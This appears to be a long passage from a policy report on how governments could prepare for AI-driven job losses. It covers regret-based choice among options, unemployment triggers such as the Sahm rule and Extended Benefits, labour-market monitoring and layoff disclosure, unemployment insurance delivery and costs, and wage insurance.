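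Past experience makes failure a serious possibility. Autor and colleagues found in 2021 that government payments made up for little of the income lost in the areas hit hardest by Chinese imports. Most of the extra money came through Social Security and Medicare, the federal pension, disability and health programmes. Late unemployment payments during the pandemic are another warning. A government that has drafted a law but never tested whether its offices could handle five times the usual number of claims has little protection. The Government Office for Science asks departments to imagine that policies they expect to work have failed, and this exercise is equally useful for contingency plans.

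### Measures worth taking in every future

Preparing as a whole costs 5 in the mild future, where waiting costs nothing, so it is not a no-regret measure, but parts of it may be. Suppose that repairing the system that pays unemployment insurance costs 2. In the mild future the repair saves 3, because people who lose their jobs for ordinary reasons get their money on time. It saves far more in the severe future, and at least 2 in the disappointing one, when firms that misjudged AI close or restructure. The repair then at least covers its cost whatever happens and whatever else the government decides.

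Better data on hiring is another candidate for a no-regret measure, but free AI courses for 10 million people are harder to justify on those grounds. The courses are useful in the Augmented Growth scenario but might do little in Transformation Economy, where AI does most of the work they teach people to supervise. They may still be a good investment, but calling them no-regret would hide the assumption that people will keep working alongside AI.

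A measure counts as no-regret only for the scenarios planners have considered. Retraining thousands of electricians looks safe if data centres keep growing, but not if investment collapses. Planners therefore need to include failures they think unlikely, because leaving them out makes some measures look safer than they are.

### What the comparison can and cannot settle

The table helps show where people disagree. Someone who prefers waiting must believe that the severe loss is much smaller than 100, that it is very unlikely, or that preparation would not work. Someone who wants the permanent programme now must think that it is cheaper than the table assumes, that the severe future is nearly certain, or that governments are bad at preparing. Evidence can help with some of these disagreements. For example, a trial run of a payment system shows whether preparation is likely to work.

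The rule ignores probability, which is useful when nobody has good estimates and misleading when one future is far more likely than the others. Adding probabilities shows how much they matter here. Leave the disappointing future aside and let *p* be the chance of the severe one. The average losses are:

- waiting: 100*p*
- preparing: 5 + 35*p*
- committing now: 40 − 10*p*

Waiting has the lowest average loss if the chance of severe disruption, *p*, is below about 8 per cent, preparing does if *p* is between about 8 and 78 per cent, and committing does if it is higher. Two ministers who put *p* at 10 and 60 per cent can therefore agree to prepare. But if preparation fails and loses 95 in the severe future, its average loss becomes 5 + 90*p*, and it is never the best choice. In this example, whether preparation works matters more than a precise forecast of AI's effects.

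The list of options also affects the result. Suppose someone proposes a vast emergency programme, started today, that would lose only 5 in the severe future but 90 in the mild one. Nobody would choose it, because its regret in the mild future is 90. But adding it to the list raises the largest regret of preparing from 10 to 35, since the smallest possible loss in the severe future is now 5. Preparing then beats the permanent programme by only 5. Officials who control the list can therefore influence the result without changing any plan's estimated losses.

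A table can't settle how to weigh one person's loss against another's. A loss of 40 could mean that every taxpayer is slightly poorer or that one region loses its main employers, and the China trade shock caused much more regional loss than economists expected. The numbers can't come from the scenarios either, because those don't estimate what a policy would cost or save. Planners can separate the losses of displaced workers from those of taxpayers and try a range of values for each. If preparing comes out ahead across most of that range, the invented units matter less.

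The table also leaves out the option of preparing now and committing later, once a government can see whether the severe future is arriving. A permanent programme is much harder to undo than preparations, because people plan their lives around the payments. This flexibility makes preparing more attractive than the table shows, but only if officials can recognise a severe transition in time to act.

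## Warning signs and triggers for action

A government that prepares now and commits to larger programmes later has to notice a severe transition early and act on it. Ministers can argue for years about whether a run of bad figures is temporary. With a trigger, legislators settle that argument beforehand by agreeing which figure will start a measure, when nobody yet knows who will need it.

### The parts of a trigger

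A trigger needs a measure, a level or rate of change that counts as a warning, a waiting period, a rule for switching off, and an agency with a duty to act. For example, a law could require the labour department to add 13 weeks to unemployment insurance when the share of people aged 25 to 54 without a job rises one percentage point above its lowest level of the past two years. The department would use a three-month average and wait until the share had stayed that high for two months. It would stop the extra weeks once the share had stayed within half a percentage point of the old low for six months.

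A fixed trigger, such as 6 per cent unemployment, is easy to explain but suits only a country where 6 per cent is unusual. A trigger based on the rate of change adjusts to local conditions, but after several years of high unemployment it no longer shows a rise. Starting a payment at one level and stopping it at a lower one keeps it from switching on and off when the figure hovers around a single number. If the law says only that the responsible officials "may" act, they can reopen the argument that the rule was meant to settle.

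Monthly figures are noisy and often revised, so a longer waiting period produces fewer false alarms, but it also delays help. Suppose, as in the earlier economy of 100 million workers, that AI displaces 3 million people a year and 1 million find new jobs. The backlog then grows by about 167,000 people a month. A three-month average lags events by about a month, the waiting period adds two more, and the statistics office takes a few weeks to publish. Over those four months or so, about 670,000 more people join the backlog. A short wait makes sense for a benefit that officials can withdraw after 13 weeks, since a false alarm costs little. A longer wait makes sense for a permanent tax or income scheme.

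### Two existing rules and how late they respond

The United States has had an automatic trigger for longer unemployment benefits since 1970. The programme, called Extended Benefits, normally adds up to 13 weeks in a state whose insured unemployment rate meets two conditions. This rate is the number of people drawing regular benefits as a share of covered workers. It must average at least 5 per cent over 13 weeks, and that average must be at least 120 per cent of the average for the same weeks in the previous two years.

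States may adopt looser alternatives. One is an insured unemployment rate of 6 per cent, with no comparison to earlier years. Another uses the ordinary unemployment rate, which must average at least 6.5 per cent over three months. That average must also be at least 110 per cent of the rate in the same months of either of the previous two years. If it reaches 8 per cent, the extension lengthens to 20 weeks. An extension lasts at least 13 weeks once it starts and cannot restart until 13 weeks after it stops.

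The standard rule is slow to trigger because it uses the insured unemployment rate, which leaves out people who have used up their regular benefits and people who never qualified, such as new graduates. In 2025 the insured rate was a little over 1 per cent nationally, while the ordinary unemployment rate was above 4 per cent. Even in the summer of 2009, when ordinary unemployment was about 9.5 per cent, the insured rate reached only about 5 per cent.

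The Sahm rule responds sooner. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, proposed it in 2019 as a trigger for automatic payments to households. It signals a recession when the three-month average of the national unemployment rate rises at least half a percentage point above its lowest three-month average of the previous 12 months. If the lowest average was 4.0 per cent, the signal comes at 4.5 per cent. The rule does not specify when the payments should end.

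The 2007–09 recession shows how far apart the two rules can be. The table applies the Extended Benefits conditions to national figures, although in practice they apply to each state's own figures.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 2007 | The recession began |
| Spring 2008 | Unemployment met the Sahm rule |
| June 2008 | Congress voted for emergency weeks of benefits |
| End of 2008 | Average unemployment reached 6.5 per cent, the optional Extended Benefits level |
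| Summer 2009 | The insured rate peaked at about 5 per cent, the standard Extended Benefits level |

By the end of 2008, about 3.6 million more people were unemployed than a year earlier. Automatic rules are supposed to act faster than Congress, but Congress had acted about six months before the optional trigger level would have started any payments. Anthropic (2026) likewise notes in its June economic policy framework that the Extended Benefits triggers can respond late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to add emergency extensions. It suggests making extensions automatic and uniform across states.

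The Sahm rule's speed comes with a risk of false alarms. In July 2024 unemployment rose to 4.3 per cent, enough to meet the rule, but no recession followed. Part of the rise came from new entrants to the labour force, many of them immigrants, who had not yet found jobs. The labour force is now shrinking, so the rule could fail to trigger while jobs disappear.

Neither rule suits a slow transition that never reverses. If unemployment rose by 0.4 points a year for ten years, from 4 to 8 per cent, the increase over any 12 months would never reach half a point, and the Sahm rule would not be triggered. The optional Extended Benefits rule would respond only after about six years. If unemployment then stayed at 8 per cent, the extra benefits would end within about two years, because the rule requires the rate to be at least 110 per cent of its level in earlier years. This requirement stops extra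 benefits from becoming permanent after a recession, but in a failed transition it would withdraw them from people who still had no work.

### The frameworks from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's framework links policy to three levels of unemployment. It uses the unemployment rate as the main trigger because people understand it, statisticians measure it regularly, and it reflects the health of the labour market.

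| Tier | Unemployment | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5 per cent, with much movement between jobs | Prepare, and give families a stake in AI's gains |
| 2 | About 10 per cent | Expand temporary income support and retraining |
| 3 | Above historical peaks | Replace income for much of the workforce and find new taxes to pay for it |

Anthropic wants its main first-tier proposal, investment accounts for every American, to start before disruption is visible because the accounts need years to grow. Waiting for any trigger would leave them too little time.

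The second tier, at 10 per cent unemployment, is a long way off. In a labour force of 170 million, a rise from 4 to 10 per cent would put 10.2 million more people out of work, taking the total from 6.8 million to 17 million. Anthropic also says that it would support government rules to manage the pace of displacement at this level, provided they applied to every firm. But these rules do most good before jobs are lost, because they protect the remaining jobs and do nothing for people already out of work.

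The third tier's threshold, "historical peaks", is too vague to use. American unemployment reached 10.8 per cent in 1982, 14.8 per cent in April 2020 and roughly 25 per cent in 1933, so the phrase could mean almost any level from 11 to 25 per cent. The framework also lacks waiting periods and rules for moving back down a tier. It does propose giving some responsibility to a small government unit, which would track AI's effects by sector, test whether institutions could cope and flag the signals that should lead to action.

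Officials also cannot tell from an unemployment rate of, say, 10 per cent whether they face a temporary shock or a lasting fall in the demand for labour, which Anthropic thinks need different remedies. Tax credits for keeping staff, for example, might help people through a short shock but make a lasting one worse by tying income more tightly to jobs that are disappearing. The company therefore expects to phase out some first- and second-tier measures if conditions move towards the third tier. The number of people out of work for more than a year would be a better guide, but it would lag the shock by at least a year.

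OpenAI made a looser proposal in April 2026. Its *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* includes a plan to make existing programmes such as unemployment insurance and food assistance work properly at scale, then add cash, training and wage insurance that expand automatically when disruption caused by AI passes "defined thresholds". The list does not set the thresholds or specify what they would measure. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), also from OpenAI, describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". OpenAI had received more than 400 responses by June.

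Anthropic and OpenAI sell the technology that the triggers would respond to, and the choice of threshold decides when they might have to pay. Anthropic says it is willing to pay its fair share, but it is not yet ready to advocate any specific tax, and it places possible levies on AI use in its third tier, where unemployment exceeds every past peak. A company can hold these positions sincerely and still benefit from a threshold that the economy may never reach. Governments can use Anthropic's tiered structure and OpenAI's emphasis on automatic support, but they should set the thresholds themselves.

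### What the unemployment rate would miss

The unemployment rate can stay in its normal range even when many young people are missing out on jobs. As a rough illustration, suppose that workers aged 22 to 25 would have held 4 million jobs in the most exposed occupations if those jobs had grown as fast as others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 19 per cent gap in payroll data, which would mean 760,000 missing jobs. Even if all of those young people were looking for work, they would add only about 0.45 percentage points to the unemployment rate in a labour force of 170 million.

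A rise from 4.0 to under 4.5 per cent would not reach Anthropic's first tier. It would also be too slow to meet the Sahm rule, because the payroll gap opened over about three and a half years, or roughly 0.13 points a year. The true effect on unemployment is smaller than this, because many of these young people found other jobs. If all 760,000 people stopped looking for work, the rate would stay at 4.0 per cent.

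The same shortfall is easier to see among Americans aged 22 to 25, who number about 17 million. If none of the 760,000 found other work, the share of that age group with a job would fall by about 4.5 points, ten times the change in the national unemployment rate. The share would fall by the same amount whether or not they kept looking for work. If most of them found jobs elsewhere, it would barely move, so a government could use it to check whether they need help before spending money on them. The government would need to count students separately, because returning to university also lowers employment. Britain and the European Union already publish similar figures on young people who are neither working nor studying.

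The unemployment rate is better at detecting sudden, widespread displacement. In the economy of 100 million workers where the backlog grows by 2 million people a year, unemployment rises by two points a year if everyone keeps looking for work, and would meet the Sahm rule within about four months. If half the displaced people leave the labour force, unemployment rises by one point a year and takes several months longer to meet the rule. A national trigger based on unemployment is therefore a reasonable alarm for mass job loss, although it would miss a decline that starts with new graduates.

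A count of layoffs would be a poor warning sign. Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulates a market of 300 human workers and 25 firms in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. Each firm hires the cheapest adequate applicant, and chooses the person when a person and an AI cost the same. A firm can also replace a worker with AI, but only if the savings over 12 periods cover the cost of dismissal.

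In the simulation, a government that watched only layoffs would miss the larger of two rises in unemployment. When AI costs 70 per cent of the human wage, unemployment is 4.1 percentage points higher than in the same market without AI. Firms dismiss about 22 people in each run, and 94 per cent of them find work again at some point. When AI costs as much as a person, unemployment is 9.2 points higher, but no firm dismisses anyone because replacing a worker saves nothing. People still leave jobs in the ordinary way, and AI applicants take most of the openings because they apply to several firms in every period and never tire. There are also fewer openings, because firms expand to only 277 positions, compared with 312 when AI is cheaper.

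Unemployment still rose by 8.5 points at equal prices when Fofanah cut AI applications from five per period to one, so the result does not depend on AI sending more applications than people do. In the version with cheap AI, the rise ranges from 7.2 points if lower prices attract few extra sales to almost nothing if they attract many.

Fofanah makes clear that none of these figures is an estimate for a real economy. In the model, wages cannot fall, and even without AI the firms offer only about 250 positions to 300 people, so at least a sixth are always out of work. Nobody leaves the labour force, so every lost job shows up as unemployment. In a real labour market, some of the 9.2 points would appear as retirement, study or giving up the search for work, and the unemployment rate would not count them either.

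The simulation also shows why the rule for ending support matters. With cheap AI, the rise in unemployment peaks at 9.1 percentage points soon after AI arrives, narrows to 2.9 by the middle of the run as dismissed workers find jobs, then widens to 4.5 by the end. Officials who withdrew support at the first sustained improvement would do so shortly before conditions worsened again.

### Signals that track exposed workers

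In June 2026, California launched the first official monitor of AI and unemployment in the United States, the California AI-Unemployment Tracker. It takes monthly claims for unemployment insurance and scores each claimant's former occupation for exposure to AI. According to California Policy Lab's *California Launches First-in-the-Nation Tool Linking AI Exposure to Unemployment Insurance Trends* (2026), one score reflects how much of the occupation's work AI could do or speed up, and another reflects how often people already use AI for that work. Officials can compare the results by region, industry, age and education.

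Up to May 2026 the tracker showed no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations, but it did show increases among smaller groups. Workers with a master's degree or doctorate in highly exposed occupations filed about 13,000 claims a month in November 2022, and between 16,000 and 22,000 a month since mid-2023. Claims from exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area rose sharply and stayed high. In the information industry, which includes software publishers, they rose and then returned to their earlier level.

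A trigger based on these numbers could easily respond to the wrong cause. Under a rule that acted when claims ran 20 per cent above their 2022 level for six months, postgraduate claims would have triggered support around the end of 2023, when interest rates were high and technology firms were cutting staff they had hired during the pandemic. California Policy Lab warns that the tracker cannot determine whether AI caused a particular layoff. Comparing exposed workers with similar workers in less exposed jobs helps rule out some other causes, and claims from educated workers in less exposed jobs did rise less. But a slump confined to technology would still look like the effect of AI.

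California's AI-unemployment tracker counts only benefit claims, so it misses cuts in hiring. The California Employment Development Department's *Introducing The Nation's First AI-Unemployment Tracker* (2026) describes how the state will use the tracker to decide where to direct job-search help and retraining, but gives no threshold for starting either.

The Canaries Dashboard, which Stanford Digital Economy Lab runs with ADP's research arm, tracks hiring changes that benefit claims miss. It updates the payroll study every month, using data from about 25,000 firms that have been ADP clients for five years. Richardson reports in *Canaries Dashboard* that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed jobs was 3 per cent lower in July 2026 than a year earlier, the 34th consecutive month of decline. Their employment in the least exposed jobs was flat. Among those aged 26 to 30, employment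 fell by 2.1 per cent in exposed jobs and grew by 1.8 per cent in the least exposed, which suggests that the decline is reaching slightly older workers. Across all ages, employment in exposed jobs grew by 0.1 per cent.

The monthly figures fluctuate enough to need smoothing. ADP Research put the June fall among the youngest workers at 4.3 per cent, so without a waiting period, a rule set at 4 per cent would have started in June and stopped in July. A rule that acted after six consecutive months of decline would have started in March 2024 and would still be running. That start date is consistent with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's report that, with the fullest adjustment for other causes, the decline in exposed occupations becomes statistically significant in 2024, and that earlier falls probably had little to do with AI.

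Forces other than AI also affect employment. In the past year, employment of young women fell by 5.4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 3.6 per cent in the least exposed fifth. Employment of young men fell by 3.1 per cent in the most exposed fifth and rose by 1.1 per cent in the least exposed. A trigger based on the gap between exposed and less exposed jobs would therefore respond more strongly to the men's losses (a gap of 4.2 percentage points) than to the women's (1.8 points), although women's employment did worse in both groups. A trigger based on the raw decline would respond more strongly to the women's losses, but it would count losses that AI probably did not cause.

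A dashboard is easier to use as a warning than as a legal trigger. The set of firms changes each month as the five-year window moves, which could alter past figures. The data belong to a private company that could stop sharing them. Some of the dashboard's breakdowns rely on Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. To release money automatically, a government would need its own access to payroll records and a method fixed in law.

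Official statistics can come under pressure too. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after a weak jobs report. Any figure that triggers billions in benefits will attract similar pressure, so the law should also protect the people who produce it.

### Asking employers whether AI was the cause

Governments can also ask firms directly why they are cutting jobs. The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act and similar state laws require American employers to give advance notice of large layoffs. In March 2025 New York added a checkbox to its notice form asking whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers who tick it must name the technology.

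Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* counted more than 750 layoff notices from 162 employers, covering nearly 28,300 workers, in the first year of reporting. No employer gave AI as the reason.

The zero may be partly accurate. Very few firms in the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's regional survey reported layoffs because of AI, though some had cut back hiring, according to the bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics. But employers also have reasons not to tick the box. Bloomberg Government's *AI's Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) warned of their reluctance before the form changed. The state changed the form without amending the law, and National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) explains that firms may not know whether they must answer, whether their software counts as automation, or whether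 AI must be the only cause or can be one of several.

Firms describe their layoffs differently to investors than to governments. According to Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, the firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas counted 142,393 announced job cuts that employers attributed to AI in 2026 up to November, against 54,694 in the same period of 2025. The 2026 figure was 21 per cent of all announced cuts. Telling investors that AI is replacing staff makes a company sound efficient, even if it is cutting costs after a bad year, whereas ticking a box on a government form brings only scrutiny. The count of announced cuts may therefore be too high, and the count from government forms is probably too low. The announcements also come in bursts, with AI becoming a common reason again in November after three quiet months.

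More states are adopting disclosure rules. On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed SB 951, which will require employers to disclose when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff and the state to publish quarterly totals. According to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, the law does not change the size thresholds, the 60-day notice period or the penalties. A similar requirement took effect in Connecticut in October. Giella also describes a bill in Congress from Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, that would require private firms and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor when AI led to layoffs.

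Better forms would still leave out small layoffs and slow reductions. New York's law applies to firms with at least 50 employees and layoffs of at least 25 people or a third of a site's workforce, according to SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs*. The federal law applies to firms with at least 100 employees and layoffs of at least 50 people. A firm that stops replacing people who leave never files a notice. A bill that New York legislators had passed by August 2026 would make firms that are publicly traded or have more than 100 employees report every year how AI has affected their hiring, including positions left unfilled. Annual reports would be too slow to trigger action, but they could show whether faster measures were picking up AI's effects or something else.

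### Whether the cause should matter

OpenAI wants support to expand when AI-driven disruption passes a threshold, while Anthropic's tiers are based on unemployment, whatever its cause. A New Jersey bill would go further than either by tying help to the cause of each person's job loss. It would give people displaced by AI an extra 26 weeks of unemployment insurance and require 90 days' notice when AI displaces more than 25 workers, according to MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks*.

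There are arguments for making a trigger depend on whether AI caused the job losses. A levy on AI companies is easier to defend if the money goes to people whom AI has harmed. Recession aid should end when the economy recovers, but someone whose occupation has disappeared may need support for several years while learning a new trade. If the trigger does not depend on the cause, money reserved for AI disruption could also go to an ordinary downturn, leaving less for the transition.

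Proving the cause of each job loss would be hard under any scheme, and the New Jersey bill would give employers and workers reasons to dispute it. Employers would have reason to deny that AI was responsible, because admitting it brings a notice duty with penalties of up to $3,000 per affected employee. Workers would have reason to insist that it was, because they would gain half a year of benefits. The state would have to investigate thousands of disputes. New York got no admissions even from a checkbox that cost employers almost nothing. Many cases also have no right answer. A translator may lose work because clients use AI themselves, a small agency may close because a rival that uses AI charges less, and a graduate may never be hired, all without an employer who can certify what happened.

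Benefits should therefore start without anyone having to show that AI caused a worker's job loss or the rise in national unemployment. Senator Wyden's bill requires no such proof, but its trigger is an unemployment rate of 8.5 per cent, which in a labour force of 170 million would mean another 7.6 million unemployed people. A lower trigger would bring help sooner. So would one based on the share of working-age people who have jobs, which would also count people who had stopped looking for work.

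Measures of exposed workers are more useful for deciding when to prepare. A government could require its labour department to test its payment systems, open more training places and report to the legislature whenever employment of young people in the most exposed jobs lagged employment in the least exposed jobs by at least 3 per cent for six months. A false alarm would do little harm, because these steps have some value anyway. The dashboard's gap was 4.3 points in June 2026 and 3 points in July, so such a rule might already apply. But anyone choosing the threshold today knows this and could set it at 2 or 5 per cent to get the result they want. To guard against this, the government could test proposed thresholds against several decades of data, including recessions unrelated to AI, before agreeing on one.

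A permanent programme is too large and too hard to reverse to be started by a formula alone. Instead, if long-term unemployment stayed above an agreed level for a year, the law could require the government to present a permanent programme within 90 days and the legislature to vote on it. The temporary payments would continue until the vote.

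## Income support if many people lose work at once

A trigger is only useful if the government can then pay people. In the United States, the first payments would come from unemployment insurance, which the states and the federal government have run together since the 1930s. It replaces part of a worker's wages for a limited time after a job ends. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* points out that the program was designed for recessions and ordinary gaps between jobs, not for a lasting change in the kinds of work employers need.

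### Who qualifies for unemployment insurance

Employers pay for US unemployment insurance through a payroll tax, and each state sets its own rules within a federal framework. Claimants must have lost a job through no fault of their own, must have earned enough over roughly the previous 12 months, and must be looking for work. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) puts the usual payment at about half the former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina stop after 12 weeks, while Massachusetts can pay for 30. In a typical state, someone who earned $1,000 a week might receive $13,000 in total (26 weeks at $500). In Florida, which caps payments at $275 a week, the same person would receive $3,300.

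These rules leave out large groups. New graduates and people returning to work after a long break have no recent earnings, and many part-time workers have earned too little. Freelancers, gig workers and other self-employed people usually have no employer to pay the tax for them. Official figures from 2022 cited by Equitable Growth show that even among unemployed people who might have been eligible, almost 75 per cent had not applied, often because they found the rules confusing or the forms off-putting.

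Excluding new entrants matters most if AI continues to affect jobs mainly through hiring. In the earlier illustration, young Americans had 760,000 fewer jobs in exposed occupations because of AI. Those who had never worked would get no benefits, however long they searched. An allowance of $250 a week for all 760,000 would cost about $9.9 billion a year, but officials would need a way to tell jobseekers from students and people taking a year off.

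Other countries have solved parts of this problem. Denmark lets new graduates who join an unemployment fund claim benefits at a reduced rate without having held a job. Britain's main benefit, Universal Credit, also requires no past earnings, but it depends on household income and savings. A graduate living alone can usually claim it, while a dismissed accountant with savings above £16,000 or a well-paid partner may get nothing. Britain therefore protects new entrants better than the United States does, but it gives many experienced workers less protection.

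### The pandemic as a test of delivery

In March 2020 weekly claims for unemployment insurance in the United States jumped from 211,000 to 6.6 million. The previous record was 695,000, in October 1982. *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (Evermore, 2026), a brief for the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group, describes how Congress created three programmes within weeks. One covered people the ordinary rules excluded, such as the self-employed. Another added weeks of payments for people who had used up their benefits, and the third added $600 to every weekly payment.

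In April nearly every state's computer system crashed. Old technology, staff shortages and unclear federal guidance delayed the new programmes, and some states took weeks to send any money, according to an audit described in Route Fifty's *Labor Department IG* (2021). States with modern systems started sooner. By May, international crime rings were filing false claims, and some states paused all payments while they looked for ways to block the fraud.

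The government eventually paid $850 billion to 53 million people, an average of about $16,000 each. Evermore credits the money with saving lives and helping the economy to recover quickly. But the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimates in *Unemployment Insurance* that fraud took between $100 billion and $135 billion, or 11 to 15 per cent of all benefits. States had recovered only $1.2 billion of fraudulent payments by May 2023. The Labor Department replied that the GAO's model probably overstates the fraud, according to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023), but it did not dispute that fraud was rampant at the start.

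One episode from the pandemic is especially relevant to AI because it shows how improvised income support can go wrong when there is no working model to copy. In August 2020, after the $600 supplement had expired, President Trump announced a replacement that required states to contribute $100 a week they did not have. The federal government then changed the rules, and the money ran out on 5 September, before half the states had started paying.

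The programme for excluded workers was only for people who were unemployed because of Covid-19. Several states asked for the reason only on the first claim, until the Labor Department told them in the autumn to collect one for every week. Those states then had to go back to everyone they had paid that year for the missing reasons, and they classed people who did not reply as overpaid. A benefit reserved for people displaced by AI would need similar checks.

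States have since repaired some of their unemployment systems. In 2021 Congress provided $2 billion to fight fraud and make payments faster and fairer. The Labor Department used part of it to send "Tiger Teams" of technology and benefits experts to states that wanted help, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2024). But Congress halved the funding in 2023, and in 2025 the Trump administration took back money that states had already received. In June 2023, 34 of 53 states and territories still ran at least some of their systems on outdated technology, according to Nextgov's *States need federal standards for tech used in unemployment programs, GAO says* (2023).

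Improper unemployment insurance payments, which include honest mistakes as well as fraud, came to about $5.6 billion in the 2025 financial year, or 14.9 per cent of the total (Miller, 2026, *Improper payments rose to $183B in 2025*). The Labor Department's inspector general is investigating how states are spending $204 million of modernisation money. As of June 2026, the department had yet to carry out ten of GAO's priority recommendations, some of them meant to prepare unemployment insurance for a downturn (GAO, 2026, *Priority Open Recommendations*).

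Job losses from AI would probably crash claims computers less often than the pandemic did, but workers would be more likely to run out of benefits. If unemployment rose from 4 to 10 per cent over two years, about 98,000 more people a week would lose work than found it. Even if all of them filed claims, the weekly total would rise from 211,000 to about 309,000, less than a twentieth of the pandemic peak. In most states, a worker who took two years to find a job would receive benefits for 26 weeks, a quarter of that time, unless an extension had started.

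### What a year of benefits would cost

Take a labour force of 170 million with 10 per cent unemployment, so that 17 million people are out of work. If 60 per cent of them receive $450 a week:

- 10.2 million people receive benefits
- each week costs about $4.6 billion
- a year costs about $240 billion

If the 153 million people still in work shared the cost equally, each would pay about $1,560 a year, or $30 a week.

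The assumption that 60 per cent receive benefits is high by present standards. In 2025 only 25 to 30 per cent of unemployed Americans were drawing regular benefits, and the average payment was between $450 and $500 a week. At those rates, a year at 10 per cent unemployment would cost between $100 billion and $130 billion, and around 12 million of the 17 million unemployed would receive nothing. The share receiving benefits usually rises in a recession, because more of the unemployed have just lost a job and Congress extends benefits. It would rise less if employers cut their workforce by hiring fewer people instead of laying people off.

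Payroll taxes are a weak way to fund income support because the number of people who might claim rises as the number of taxed jobs falls. If unemployment rose from 4 to 10 per cent, that number would grow from 6.8 million to 17 million, or from about 4 to 11 for every 100 people in work. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* warns that AI could weaken other social insurance in the same way, when ageing populations are already straining it. Governments can borrow through a recession and repay the debt after the economy recovers, but if high unemployment lasted five years, the bill would be $1.2 trillion and the recovery might not have come.

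New computer systems are cheap compared with these sums. The states that the GAO studied each expected to spend $35 million to $85 million over two to seven years. At that price, replacing the outdated systems in all 34 states and territories that have them would cost $1.2 billion to $2.9 billion, less than one week of benefits in the example. Replacing them is one of the best candidates for a no-regret measure, but only if states start several years before they need the new systems.

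The cost of cash benefits also excludes health care. Most working-age Americans get health insurance through an employer, so they often lose cover when they lose their job. Edwards (2026) argues that this is the main obstacle to any American programme for long-term unemployment, a bigger one than the labour market or the government's ability to run the programme. A family that has to buy insurance out of a $450 weekly benefit may have little left for rent. Countries with public health systems do not face this problem.

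### Proposals to strengthen the system

Most American proposals keep unemployment insurance and change its rules. NELP wants Congress to pass an overhaul introduced by Senators Ron Wyden and Michael Bennet and Representative Don Beyer, which resembles the recommendations of bipartisan commissions in 1980 and 1996. Evermore argues that adding emergency programs to a broken system failed in the pandemic and would fail again. Wyden's separate October bill would make support last longer in a crisis.

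Horwitz and Moller (2026), in *AI Disruption Plan*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, propose a national minimum benefit and automatic extensions when layoffs spike. They would pay for this by taxing investment income more like wages and by ending a rule that wipes out the tax on investment gains when the owner dies. They estimate that the first change would raise about $40 billion a year. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that one version of the second would raise more than $200 billion over a decade, so together the two would raise about $60 billion a year.

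In *Resilient by Design*, Marinescu (2025) proposes two tiers of support because it is uncertain how long job losses would last. If unemployment is temporary, workers displaced by AI would get longer benefits, retraining and wage insurance. If large numbers of people stay out of work, the emphasis would move to a guaranteed income.

| Proposal | Who would gain | What they would receive | Who would pay |
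|---|---|---|---|
| Wyden's October bill | Unemployed people, especially where benefits are short | At least 26 weeks, and up to 52 when unemployment is 8.5% | Federal government for the extended weeks |
| Horwitz and Moller | More displaced workers, plus older workers who take a pay cut | A national minimum benefit; part of the lost wage | Investors and heirs, about $60 billion a year |
| Marinescu | Workers displaced by AI, then people without lasting work | Longer benefits and wage insurance, then a guaranteed income | For the guaranteed income, a tax on the digital economy |

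Third Way's $60 billion a year would cover a quarter of the cost of a $240 billion year. The taxes would also bring in money in good years, so four years of saving would pay for one bad year. But revenue from investment gains falls when share prices do, so an investment bust would cut it just as claims rose. The trigger is a bigger problem. A trigger based on a spike in layoffs would miss a slow fall in hiring, and the people affected could not claim anything unless eligibility were widened.

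Equitable Growth also wants longer and higher benefits and easier rules, but warns that even a reformed system would fall short if AI changed the structure of the labour market. It followed that brief with five policy planks in November 2026. In September, its *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance* called for income support alongside other help that keeps people attached to the labour market.

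*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes that unions run a revamped system of jobless benefits and retraining. Unions could help people who find the present rules confusing, and there is a precedent in Denmark, where unemployment funds have close links with unions. But a far smaller share of American workers belong to unions, and employers would probably oppose a scheme whose stated aims include helping unions organise.

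The usual objection to longer or higher benefits is that they make people look for work less urgently. Dynan and colleagues cite research showing that unemployed people search harder and accept lower wages as their benefits near an end. Equitable Growth cites Californian records from 2000 to 2020 showing that benefits at their existing level did little to reduce work. The objection is also weaker when jobs are scarce. If ten people compete for one vacancy and one of them stops looking, another will fill it, so total employment hardly changes. Dynan and colleagues also cite research finding that the best level of benefits is therefore higher when jobs are scarce. A government could extend benefits when unemployment is high and shorten them as vacancies return.

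### Wage insurance

Wage insurance is meant for workers who soon find a new job but at much lower pay, a loss that unemployment insurance doesn't cover. If someone who earned $800 a week took a job at $640, a scheme that paid half the gap would add $80 a week, or about $8,300 over two years.

The best evidence on wage insurance comes from a small American programme for people aged 50 or over who had lost jobs because of foreign trade. It paid up to half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years and did not require them to retrain. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) used records of 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms to compare people who lost their jobs just after turning 50 with people who lost them just before. Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which lowers employment. To remove that effect, the economists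 subtracted the difference at age 50 among workers whose applications for trade assistance the government had refused.

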